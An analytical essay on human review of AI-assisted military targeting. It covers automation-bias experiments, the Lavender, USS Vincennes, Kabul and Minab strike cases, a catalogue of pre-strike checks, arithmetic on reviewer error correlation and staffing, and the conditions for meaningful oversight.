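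Reducing one of these errors does not necessarily reduce the other. If a commander tells reviewers to be more sceptical after a bad strike, they will probably reject more of the software's mistakes but also more of its correct calls, which is the same trade-off as moving an observer's threshold. Training can also affect only one of the errors, because they arise in different situations. Automation bias occurs when a reviewer abandons a correct judgement in favour of the software's wrong one, and algorithm aversion occurs when she keeps a wrong judgement even though the software is right. Learning to spot the software's wrong labels may therefore not make her better at noticing her own mistakes.

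### How much a reviewer adds

In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, software flagged 9 of the 10 hostile ones and 49.5 of the other 990, so 15% of its alerts were right. The table shows the alerts that remain after different reviewers check them.

| Reviewer | True alerts passed | False alerts passed | Share of passed alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
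| Passes 95% of true alerts, stops 80% of false ones | 8.55 | 9.9 | 46% |
| Passes 95% of true alerts, stops 20% of false ones | 8.55 | 39.6 | 18% |
| Passes 50% of true alerts, stops 80% of false ones | 4.5 | 9.9 | 31% |
| Rejects half of all alerts at random | 4.5 | 24.75 | 15% |

Although the second reviewer is good, more than half of the vehicles she approves are not hostile. She would have to reject 98% of the false alerts for nine out of ten approved vehicles to be hostile. The third reviewer, who mostly agrees with the software, adds almost nothing, although the records would list a person's approval for every target. The fourth is too suspicious of the software and rejects half of the real targets.

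The last reviewer rejects far more alerts than the third but doesn't improve the share of remaining alerts that are correct, so a high rejection rate doesn't prove that a check is useful. These reviewers can find the hostile vehicle that the software missed only if they also look at vehicles it didn't flag.

### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how readily people give up their own answer when a machine contradicts it. In their first experiment, 135 undergraduates each went through 12 rounds of a simulated drone mission.

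1. The participant saw eight grey aerial pictures of buildings, each for 0.65 seconds. Four carried a tick, meaning enemies, and four carried a tilde (~), meaning civilians.
2. One of the pictures came back without its symbol. The participant had to say which symbol it had carried, and how confident they were.
3. A humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, agreed or disagreed. It disagreed in half of the rounds, whether or not the participant was right.
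4. The participant answered again, gave a new confidence rating, and chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

Participants reversed 58.3% of their identifications when the robot disagreed and kept 98.8% when it agreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. In 61.9% of those rounds, their decision about firing was also the opposite of what their first answer implied. The robot's physical presence made no difference.

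The robot contradicted participants without regard to the picture, and because participants were usually right, it was usually wrong when it disagreed. If their first answers were as accurate in those rounds as in the rest, the figures imply that they gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. They still had some idea of which answers to keep, and those who kept their answers had been more confident initially.

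The second experiment, with 423 American adults online, compared the humanoid with a talking machine that had no human shape and with one that gave its verdicts in a text box. When the machine disagreed, participants reversed 67.3% of their identifications, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The machine's appearance and manner made little difference, with reversal rates of 67.9%, 68.9% and 65.1%. The drop in accuracy is slightly odd, because people were less likely to reverse first answers that were right. Accuracy could have fallen that far only if first answers were better than average in the rounds where the machine disagreed.

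The task tested memory for symbols and didn't require participants to interpret images. They also couldn't check the robot's claim, because the symbol had disappeared. Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble military target identification. They designed it to make people uncertain about a decision that felt grave, and they conveyed that gravity by showing participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike.

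Participants also received no feedback, so they could not learn that the robot was useless. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have become suspicious of a robot that disagreed half the time. But people who feel they are doing little better than guessing would expect even an excellent robot to disagree about that often. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task well above their own. Given that belief, it was reasonable to change their answers. Their mistake was to believe the robot was competent when their only evidence was its introduction, in which it said it could be wrong, and a practice round in which it agreed with them.

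The results fit the definition of automation bias only loosely, because the evidence against the machine was participants' fading memory. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so participants might have deferred as much to a confident colleague. In both experiments, participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which is mildly reassuring for targeting.

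### Identifying aircraft with advice

Horowitz and Kahn did include human advisers. They surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used a guide to an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most test rounds, they then got advice and could change their answer. The adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

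Participants' willingness to switch to the AI's answer rose and then fell as their background in AI increased. The background score combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background, 25% at the peak and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

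The measure doesn't fully support that interpretation, because switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, and these figures count switches to right and wrong advice together. The fall at the upper end is also based on few people, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, which had no time limit, and people who are close to guessing have little reason to prefer their own answers to anyone else's.

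### The West Point comparison

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. To separate good switches from bad ones, they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against the guide.

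| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all the rounds in the first row, including those in which the error was impossible. For example, nobody could follow wrong advice in a round where the advice was right. The last row counts only rounds with wrong advice, about half of the total, which is the main reason its figures are roughly twice as high. Those figures are also adjusted for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. The estimates are uncertain, but the 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap.

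The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to interpret. If the AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, the cadets "rejected" right advice in 229 of roughly 258 rounds, or 89%. Distrust probably doesn't explain all of these, because the count seems to include rounds in which a cadet named the aircraft correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. They conclude that the cadets' training reduced automation bias without reducing algorithm aversion. This may be true, but to test it they would need to count only the rounds in which the first answer was wrong and the AI was right.

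The evidence on automation bias is better, though the cause of the difference between the cadets and the public is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains it but say they cannot prove this. The cadets also differed from the public in other ways.

- The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had become widely used. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying the aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that most people still know little about AI. But three years of using chatbots that make mistakes could have made students anywhere more careful.
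- The cadets were better at the task. They got 77% right in practice, against 52% for the matched public.
- The cadets attended one American institution, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets were 72% male and the public 43%.
- Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, in return for a small course credit.

The statistical adjustment deals with some of this, but it cannot remove the effect of the survey date, because every cadet answered in 2025. The analysis also gives little support to the idea that knowing about AI protects people from following wrong advice. Once cadets were separated from the public, neither AI background nor practice score predicted who followed it.

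The cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it described it as still in training. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to the cadets or to the matched public, so part of what looks like automation bias may be the ordinary influence of any second opinion.

### Meeting the machine halfway

In all of these experiments, people had to keep their answer or switch. Love and colleagues let people move part of the way. Their 89 participants estimated how much of a moving pattern was blue and how much was orange, saw a recommendation, and gave a second estimate. The measure of trust was the weight of advice:

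weight = (second estimate − first estimate) / (recommendation − first estimate).

A weight of 0 means ignoring the recommendation, 1 means adopting it, and 0.5 means moving halfway toward it. After each trial, participants saw the true proportion. The recommendations were accurate at first, then poor for a while, then accurate again. The errors in the table are average distances from the true proportion, in percentage points.

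| Recommendations | Error of first estimate | Error of recommendation | Error of second estimate | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.06 | 0.75 | 1.58 | 0.57 |
| Poor | 2.91 | 5.00 | 2.75 | 0.32 |
| Accurate again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 1.79 | 0.46 |

Participants adjusted their trust in the right direction, which the people in Holbrook's experiments could not do. But they still gave accurate recommendations too little weight, since adopting them outright would have halved their remaining error. Their trust also recovered only partly after the period of poor recommendations, which made them less accurate. Their second estimates were worse at the end than at the beginning, even though their first estimates had improved.

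Most people seemed to take a fairly constant weighted average of their own estimate and the machine's recommendation. This pattern best described the behaviour of 77 of the 89 people in at least one of the two accurate phases. Only four consistently gave more weight to recommendations that were far from their own estimate, and nobody consistently gave them less. Few people, then, treated a surprising recommendation as a sign that the machine had failed. On the first trial with a poor recommendation, people still moved about halfway towards it before seeing the correct answer.

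Averaging two estimates works well when they are similarly good and err for different reasons, but badly when one of them doesn't mean what it appears to mean. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a pickup has a machine gun at 10%, and the detector gives a score of 0.9. Averaging the two produces 50%. But on the road in the earlier example, where guns were rare, that score meant a chance of only about 8%, so the analyst would have become much more suspicious of the pickup for no good reason.

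Colour patterns are very different from drone video, so analysts may not average probabilities in this way. The participants also didn't know where the recommendations came from, though the setting suggested a computer.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies' results are closer than the headline figures suggest, because the percentages have different denominators. Holbrook's 58.3% is a share of the rounds in which the machine disagreed, while the cadets' 3.9% is a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice. A fairer comparison is how often people gave up a right answer when the machine wrongly contradicted them. If cadets and the public were as accurate in the easier rounds as in the practice rounds, the adjusted estimates imply that cadets gave up a right answer about 11% of the time and the public about 35%. The figure for Holbrook's first experiment was about 53%, so a large gap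 remains, though these numbers are rough.

The most likely reason for the difference is that only the cadets could check the answer. A cadet who doubted the AI could look at the wing again. Holbrook's participants could look at the picture for as long as they liked, but the symbol was no longer there. A targeting analyst may be able to check an image again for a rifle, but not for membership of an armed group.

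This also makes the effect of time pressure harder to judge. The cadets had 10 seconds or less for a first identification and still resisted most of the bad advice, while Holbrook's participants had unlimited time and gave in more often. A short deadline matters if it keeps a reviewer from consulting available evidence, but extra time doesn't help without evidence to consult.

It is unclear how the stakes affect people's willingness to defer to a machine. Research on algorithm aversion suggests that people trust machines less as decisions become more serious, yet people deferred most in the experiment that emphasized the deaths of children. The tasks also differed in many other ways, so the stakes may not have affected the result. Participants in these studies could not actually kill anyone or lose their careers.

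The participants were students, members of the public and cadets who had not yet commanded soldiers. None of the studies tested working drone crews or experienced imagery analysts. The cadets were the closest to these groups, but they were matching shapes to a guide, which leaves out most of what makes identifying people difficult. The experiments also tested only errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice from the software, so they give no estimate of how often reviewers miss something because the software failed to mark it.

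### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known allegation of cursory checking in war concerns Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024, Israeli journalists reported that the military had used it to mark people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. Unnamed intelligence officers said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

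Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think the early accounts of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that human commanders chose to accept.

If the officers' account is accurate, the check could have caught very few mistakes. When nearly everyone on a list is male, a reviewer who only confirms that the target is a man will approve almost all the false alerts along with the true ones, as the first reviewer in the table does. The main weakness would be the question reviewers asked. Twenty seconds can be enough to spot something visible, but deciding whether a man belongs to an armed group takes longer because it means reading intercepts and reports.

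If Kahn and colleagues are right, better reviewers might not have changed much either. A reviewer who approves a doubtful target because his commander has accepted a certain rate of error is following policy, and may know that the software could be wrong. To tell the two explanations apart, outsiders would need the military's records of how long reviewers spent on each target, what they looked at, how many recommendations they rejected, and how many of the people they approved as targets turned out not to be fighters.

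### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

People can also go wrong by ignoring accurate data from a machine. The American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The crew had mistaken it for an F-14 fighter, and 290 people died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of algorithm aversion, saying that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner but the crew rejected the identification.

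The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reports that Aegis tracked the aircraft accurately, but that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify an aircraft's type. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that identifying the type still required human judgement. He also found that the sensors gave no clear indication that the aircraft was not an F-14.

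A person supplied the F-14 label. Aircraft transponders reply to radio queries in several modes, and Iranian F-14s used a military one called Mode II. Soon after the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used, an operator picked up a Mode II reply, probably from another aircraft on the ground. He had left his equipment pointing at the airfield instead of tracking the Airbus. He announced an F-14, and the crew entered that label into the system. The Mode II signal did not return, and from then on the ship's radar system showed only Mode III, which civilian aircraft use.

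Iranian military aircraft were known to use both modes, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, so a Mode III signal did not show whether the aircraft was civilian or military. An officer had a sailor look for the flight in the published schedule, but the sailor did not find it. The room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.

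The crew did contradict the machine about altitude. The ship's recorded data showed the Airbus climbing, and it was above 13,000 feet when the ship launched its missiles. But in the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, the crew member who relayed tactical information began reporting that it was descending, as an attacker might, though his own console would have shown it climbing. Military doctors who examined the case suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone convinced of an attack rejects data that do not fit. This resembles the confirmation bias that investigators found in the Kabul strike.

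The ship's senior air-defence adviser passed the report to the captain without checking it, although the altitude was on a console in front of him. He later said he had relied on people he knew to be reliable. The captain was concentrating on the gunboats and on the large screens, which could not show altitude in real time. The crew therefore relied on each other's word for the altitude instead of the machine's reading, and for the aircraft's type they relied on a label in the machine that one of them had supplied.

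Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably wasn't, because the aircraft was approaching fast, had not answered warnings, and could still have attacked from its true height. If Crowe was right, a correct altitude reading might not have saved the passengers. Still, the adviser had time to check the altitude at a glance. Crowe recommended that the Navy look into showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

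## Checks made on a single target before an attack

The air-defence adviser on the Vincennes could have checked the airliner's altitude by glancing at his console. Most checks on a target take longer, and each catches only certain errors. The table lists nine checks in the order staff would usually make them. Staff normally have time for all of them before a planned attack on a building, but a crew that has just found a vehicle may have to skip some.

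| Check | Error it catches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the imagery, and a comparison with a recent picture | The site's use has changed | Minutes, or longer if a satellite has to take a new picture |
| No-strike list and public maps | The target is a protected place, or the wrong building | Seconds by computer, plus time to resolve conflicts |
| Second sensor or angle | A shape looks like something else from one side or in one kind of image | A few minutes' flying, or another aircraft |
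| Watching over time | Ordinary activity looks suspicious in a short clip | Hours of an aircraft's time |
| Independent reviewer | The first observer saw what they expected to see | A second trained person |
| Written legal reason | Nobody has established why the law allows the attack | A few minutes' writing |
| Person assigned to argue against the attack | The team has overlooked an innocent explanation | One person's time and a short argument |
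| Last look for civilians | Someone has arrived since approval | Under a minute, if somebody is free to look |
| Conditions for aborting | The attack continues despite new information | Some lawful targets escape |

### Old pictures and protected places

An old picture may still be accurate. From its date, staff can tell only how long the site could have changed without anyone looking.

In July 2026 CNN reported, citing three unnamed people, that before the strike on the school in Minab, the Pentagon's target-development software had contained warnings marking old data that staff needed to verify again. Commanders reportedly set the warnings aside to move quickly. According to CNN's account, summarised in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had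 updated mobile and higher-threat sites first, which left fixed sites like the school largely unverified. Central Command declined to comment.

A flagged site could join the strike list only if a senior officer approved it, according to a Greek summary of the same report, sofokleous10.gr's *CNN* (2026). That safeguard failed because officers gave their approval, which two of the sources attributed to "expediency", according to the American broadcaster KEYT. The warning may also have appeared on so much of the list that a commander could not use it to tell which few sites had become schools. A recent picture could have helped, since satellite images from December 2025 showed dozens of people apparently playing in the school's yard.

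CNN's account seems to conflict with the later report that some Central Command staff expected Maven to warn them about outdated information. They could both be true if the warnings about the site appeared in the target-development software but were not carried over to Maven.

The next check compares the target's coordinates with the no-strike list. At Kunduz, this would have shown that the gunship was aiming at a listed hospital. MIDB, the database that still listed the Minab school as a military site, also holds the national no-strike lists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Comparing a target list with a no-strike list from the same database can catch a clerical error, but both lists will be wrong about a building if nobody has recorded that it became a school.

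Searching public maps for a target can reveal errors in a military database, because other people compile the maps and are less likely to make the same errors. The search should also cover the surroundings. At Minab, searching within 100 metres of the damaged compound building closest to the school would have included the school. The drawback is that many real military sites also have a shop or a clinic within 100 metres, so somebody has to look into each match.

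### A second look at the same thing

A second view is most useful when it could reveal a mistake in the first. Vehicles are easier to identify from the side, so a drone crew that sees only the front of one can improve its chances of identifying it by flying round to the side. After dawn, a daylight camera might show that the long warm object a man is carrying is a shovel. A second thermal camera pointed from the same direction would add much less. Neither camera would show which side the man is on, whatever the angle.

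Watching for longer helps only if the camera could show something that counts against the attack. Observers can test this by writing down, before they start, what they would expect to see if the target were civilian. For a suspected headquarters, the list might include children arriving on a weekday morning. For the white Corolla in Kabul, it might have included a stop at an aid organisation's office, and staff would then have had to look up that office. If the observers can't think of anything to list, they need a source of information other than the video.

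The evidence for long observation is mixed. In Uruzgan and Kabul, long observation made the watchers more confident in a mistake. It also requires an aircraft that could be used elsewhere, and the observers need regular relief.

### Why two reviewers can be worth little more than one

Suppose two reviewers look at the same 100 wrongly identified targets, and each misses 20. If their errors are independent, the second reviewer catches 80% of the 20 that the first one missed, so four get past both. If they always make the same errors, all 20 get past both and the second reviewer has added nothing. For cases in between, let *m* be the share each reviewer misses and *r* the correlation between their errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Then

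share missed by both = *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

| Correlation between errors | Wrong targets missed by both, of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 1 | 20 |

A correlation of only 0.25 between reviewers' errors doubles the number of errors that get through. Errors become correlated when reviewers look at the same picture, have heard the same warning about a white car, or use the same database, as at Minab.

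The 4% figure also assumes that either reviewer can stop the attack. If both must object to stop it, 36 of the 100 wrong targets get through, which is worse than with one reviewer. However, letting either reviewer stop an attack means that more real targets are rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of real targets and their errors are independent, together they reject 19%.

A headquarters could measure how correlated two reviewers' errors are by adding targets it knows to be wrong to the queue and counting how many both reviewers approve. This would also show whether adding a third reviewer would be worth the time.

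Staff should give the reviewer the raw video without the first observer's labels or the chat log, and ask her what she sees and what else it could be. She should write down her answer before talking to anyone. If she already knows that the crew has reported a rifle, her judgement is no longer independent.

An analyst's separate judgement also has to reach the person who approves the attack. In the Uruzgan case, analysts made a separate judgement and were right about the children, but their judgement went through the crew whose reading it contradicted. In Kabul, the support teams operating the surveillance aircraft could pass context to the strike cell only through a secure chat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

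### Writing down why the attack is lawful

A target record can have one line for what the object is and another for why the law allows an attack on it. The first might read "pickup, four people, one long object, thermal image at 05:34". The second has to give a reason not found in the first, such as a named informant's report of seeing the same men lay a mine that evening. If the second line only repeats the first, nobody has established the men's legal status.

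American policy already draws a similar distinction. Department of Defense Instruction 3000.17, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), calls for identification criteria that cover the sources used and how certain staff must be about the target's location and about its function, which they can't determine from the location alone.

Lieutenant General Said, who reviewed the Kabul strike, said the process broke down at the inference that the intelligence referred to that particular house and car. If an officer had been required to write down why this was the car in the threat report, the officer would have had to cite its visit to a suspected compound and a series of ordinary errands.

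This argument rests on cases, and a trial in which some teams wrote the reason and others did not would strengthen it. The second line could also become boilerplate. Language models make that more likely because they can write a fluent justification for almost any target in seconds.

### Someone to argue against the attack

Said's review recommended having someone with the strike team whose job is to question its conclusions, according to Army Times (2021). Militaries call this role, whether filled by a person or a group, a red team. Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* reports that the recommendation was meant for fast self-defence strikes like the one in Kabul.

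Unlike an independent reviewer, who knows as little as possible about the targeting team's beliefs, a red team knows all of them and looks for gaps in the reasoning. In Kabul, the driver's boss handed him a laptop bag, and the targeting cell matched this to intelligence about the airport bombing three days earlier, according to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*. A red team could have asked how many people in Kabul carry a laptop bag to work, and what the cell had seen the driver do that an aid worker would not. The article says it is hard to imagine why the military had no such arrangement long before 2021.

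In his review, Said suggested that red-teaming might help, but he did not test it. Colleagues may discount objections from someone whose job is to object, especially if she objects to everything. She is more useful if she has to name one observation that would settle the matter, such as the car's number plate, and has the authority to make the crew look for it. This also limits the delay to the time the crew needs for that one check.

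### The last look, and when to stop

An attack can be approved hours before the weapon is ready, and people move in the meantime. *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*, by Kaufman and Liebermann, reports that there was evidence of children at the site two minutes before the launch. Investigators found it by studying the footage carefully, without the pressure of the moment.

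A crew is badly placed to make this check by itself, because the sensor operator has zoomed in on the aimpoint and everyone has spent hours looking for a bomber. It makes sense to give one person only the task of searching for civilians, with a wider view if a second camera is available. For a cruise missile, another sensor has to provide the last look. A missile flying at 880 km/h takes more than an hour to cover 1,000 km, so a street that was empty at launch may have children in it when the missile arrives.

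The check takes little effort, but it cannot detect civilians who enter the target area after the weapon is released. A crew guiding a missile by laser can sometimes steer it onto empty ground in its last seconds, if someone has chosen the spot beforehand. The Pentagon's instruction includes weapons with a planned way to abort after launch in its list of extra measures that commanders may choose.

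The conditions for stopping should be fixed before the attack begins, when nobody is yet committed to it. They might include the following.

- The coordinates and the description lead to different buildings.
- The crew loses sight of the vehicle and cannot show that the one it finds again is the same.
- Anyone on the net reports a possible child.
- New intelligence changes who is expected to attack, or when.

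The first condition would have stopped the gunship's attack at Kunduz. The last would have returned the decision on the Kabul strike to its commander when the late report about the attackers' timing arrived. Some fighters will escape under these rules, and some may learn to keep children nearby. A commander can reduce the number who escape by treating a stop as a pause for the crew to look again.

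### How software can help with a check

Software that proposes targets can also help people check them. Its simplest use here is to compare two pictures and mark what has changed. For an object in a live image, developers can also choose how much of the software's judgement the reviewer sees, and when.

One option is to show users the system's uncertainty. Kahn and colleagues compared West Point cadets with young members of the public. The cadets switched their answers more often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, but the members of the public switched at almost the same rate either way, 11.7% and 11.4%. A warning about reliability may therefore change the behaviour of only some users. The cadets' response also doesn't show that the label made them more accurate, because the experimenters assigned right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions.

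Another option is to withhold the software's label until the reviewer has given her own answer. This keeps the label from influencing her first answer and leaves a record of how often she changed it. It takes longer, and she may miss a small shape in the bushes that she would have noticed with a box drawn around it. A compromise is to mark the place without naming the object.

Participants at West Point and in Holbrook's experiments all answered before they saw any advice. Some still gave up correct answers when the advice wrongly contradicted them, so answering first does not always prevent this mistake. It may still help, but these experiments cannot show whether it does, because no participants saw the advice first. A proper test would use real sensor images and randomly assign analysts to see the label before or after answering. It would measure how many label errors they missed, how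 many correct labels they rejected and how long they took.

Kahn and colleagues cite two studies of how people use automated software. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs get people to check the software's output for themselves. Explanations can backfire when they are simplistic or hard to follow, particularly with users who know little about AI. Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. As recognition improves, reviewers will see fewer mistakes and probably get worse at catching them. Planting errors would keep them in practice, though a similar measure also increased false alarms in experiments on rare targets.

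### The Kabul recommendations and current policy

The full report on the Kabul strike is classified, but the public summary, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), lists three recommendations for strikes in towns and under time pressure. The December 2023 instruction has a similar provision for each.

| Kabul review | Instruction 3000.17 |
|---|---|
| Procedures to reduce the risk of confirmation bias | Commands must have guidance on efforts, "such as red teaming", to reduce misidentification |
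| Better sharing of the overall picture during a mission | The guidance must cover information sharing among everyone responsible for targeting |
| A review of how staff check for civilians before a strike | Planners must include information about civilians and their daily patterns, where relevant and practicable |

The instruction also requires guidance on no-strike lists, including a way for aid organisations to nominate places for them. But most of these provisions only require commands to write guidance. The section on planning and conducting operations sets no maximum age for imagery. It also does not require a red team to examine every target, so a command could comply with the instruction and still attack a target that nobody had argued against.

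The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, still listed the instruction as current guidance in June 2026. But a month earlier, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) had warned that the department might not be complying with it after losing many of the staff it depends on.

The joint targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, is not public. Bloomberg reporters who saw it found that vetting by the intelligence agencies is still an "optional process", according to the Los Angeles Times. Vetting officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is, so this step is the most likely to reveal that a building's use has changed. Under the revised doctrine, commands should also consider criteria for positive identification. The Joint Staff called the section on these criteria a key update.

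### The time budget

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. One person reviewing them all in that time would have had about 86 seconds for each. At 30 minutes per target, the reviews would take 500 hours of work, or 21 people working for 24 hours without a break.

People can't review targets continuously without breaks, and their accuracy falls on long watches. With a ten-minute break after every target, a reviewer can check 12 targets in an eight-hour shift, so checking 1,000 targets in one shift takes 84 people. Adding an independent second reviewer for each target raises this to 167.

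Staff can review planned targets before a campaign begins. Nine people could do the same 1,000 reviews over ten working days, or 17 people with the second reviewer included. A five-minute look at fresh imagery of each target on the eve of the attack would add about 83 hours of work, which 11 people could do in one shift. Staff can also save time by giving the full half-hour only to targets where a mistake is plausible, such as a walled building at the edge of a town, and less to targets such as a radar on a bare hilltop.

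These sums assume that recent evidence is already on file. The United States began updating several thousand old target records for North Korea in 2017, and the critical ones took more than a year. Trained people are also scarce. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, said he could barely find anyone to fill targeting jobs even then.

Strikes had hit 13,000 targets in Iran by the end of the war's first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Reviewing each target for half an hour would take 6,500 hours, and staff could not have reviewed before the war any targets they discovered during the fighting. Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely did what its programmers intended, but that the people behind it may be unable to keep up. Critics made the same point at a hearing in Washington in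 September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

Thorough review may have been possible on the first day despite the numbers, because those attacks were planned. Maven also saved time in drawing up the lists, which commanders could have spent on checks. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible.

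### When delay costs lives

Checking a target takes time, and a bomber may attack before the check is finished. Three days before the Kabul strike, an attack had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans, and intelligence pointed to another. The public summary of Said's review stresses that he had plenty of time to study the evidence, unlike the people who carried out the strike.

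Whether a check is worth the delay depends mostly on how likely the enemy is to act during it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car has a 50% chance of carrying a bomb that would kill 100 people, and that a mistaken strike would kill ten. A ten-minute check that catches 40% of mistakes would save two lives on average (50% × 40% × 10). If a bomber has a 2% chance of striking within those ten minutes, waiting would lose one life on average (50% × 2% × 100), so the check is worth making. If the chance is 10%, waiting would lose five lives on average, so attacking at once is better.

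Waiting usually does much less harm when the target is a fixed building. The Los Angeles Times reported that planners wanted the first day's strikes to paralyse Iran's armed forces before they could respond. Delaying the whole list might therefore have led to American deaths, but moving one doubtful building to the second day would probably have done very little harm.

A broader objection is that such policies treat American soldiers as the main danger to civilians, when the enemy starts the war and uses human shields. The Federalist Society's *Refocus Civilian Harm Mitigation on Fighting Enemy War Crimes* calls for abolishing the instruction on these grounds. The objection has some force against rules that make commanders give up attacks they know to be lawful, but less against checks on what the target is, because a missile that hits a school by mistake also fails to hit the enemy.

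The law requires an attacker to verify a target as far as is feasible, as Human Rights Watch (2026) notes in its discussion of Minab. Lawyers generally read "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. Soldiers under fire with a single camera may therefore attack after less verification than planners with weeks to prepare, but they still need a reason to believe that the target is military, and they can't ignore a child on the screen.

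What the law accepts is less clear when the attacker caused the shortage of time. A commander who schedules 1,000 targets for one day with too few reviewers can truthfully say that nobody had half an hour for each, but he could feasibly have started the reviews earlier or left the doubtful sites for later.

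## Who oversees the system, and what makes that oversight work

A reviewer who has 86 seconds for each target approves or rejects one attack at a time. The people who oversee the system that produces the recommendations decided how many targets to attack that day, bought the software and chose the score at which an object goes on the list. If the software makes the same mistake in a hundred places, the reviewer may see it once and take it for a fluke. Someone who compares all the cases could notice the pattern and change the software or stop using it.

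### Approval and control

American officials answer worries about AI by pointing to the person who approves the attack. Defense Secretary Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," according to Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. In September, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a hearing on military AI held by the congressional Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times.

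Both statements can be true, because Hegseth was talking about who makes the final choice and Mysyshyn about whether that person has the information, time and ability to challenge a recommendation. Mysyshyn gave no figures for how often reviewers accept wrong recommendations, and the Pentagon could answer her by publishing that rate.

The commission opened the hearing with a case from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. The panic Ellison saw was evidence that no drone picture would have given him, and he had the authority to act on it.

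Oversight depends on five conditions, which apply differently to the two jobs.

| Condition | Person approving one attack | People overseeing the system |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information | The image, its date and evidence from outside the picture | Error rates in the conditions where units use the software |
| Time | Long enough to examine that evidence | Long enough to test the software before more units get it |
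| Competence | Knows what the sensor and the software tend to get wrong | Can interpret test results and knows the law |
| Authority to refuse | Can stop the attack | Can restrict the software or withdraw it |
| Records | Writes down the reason for the decision | Can compare many decisions with what turned out to be true |

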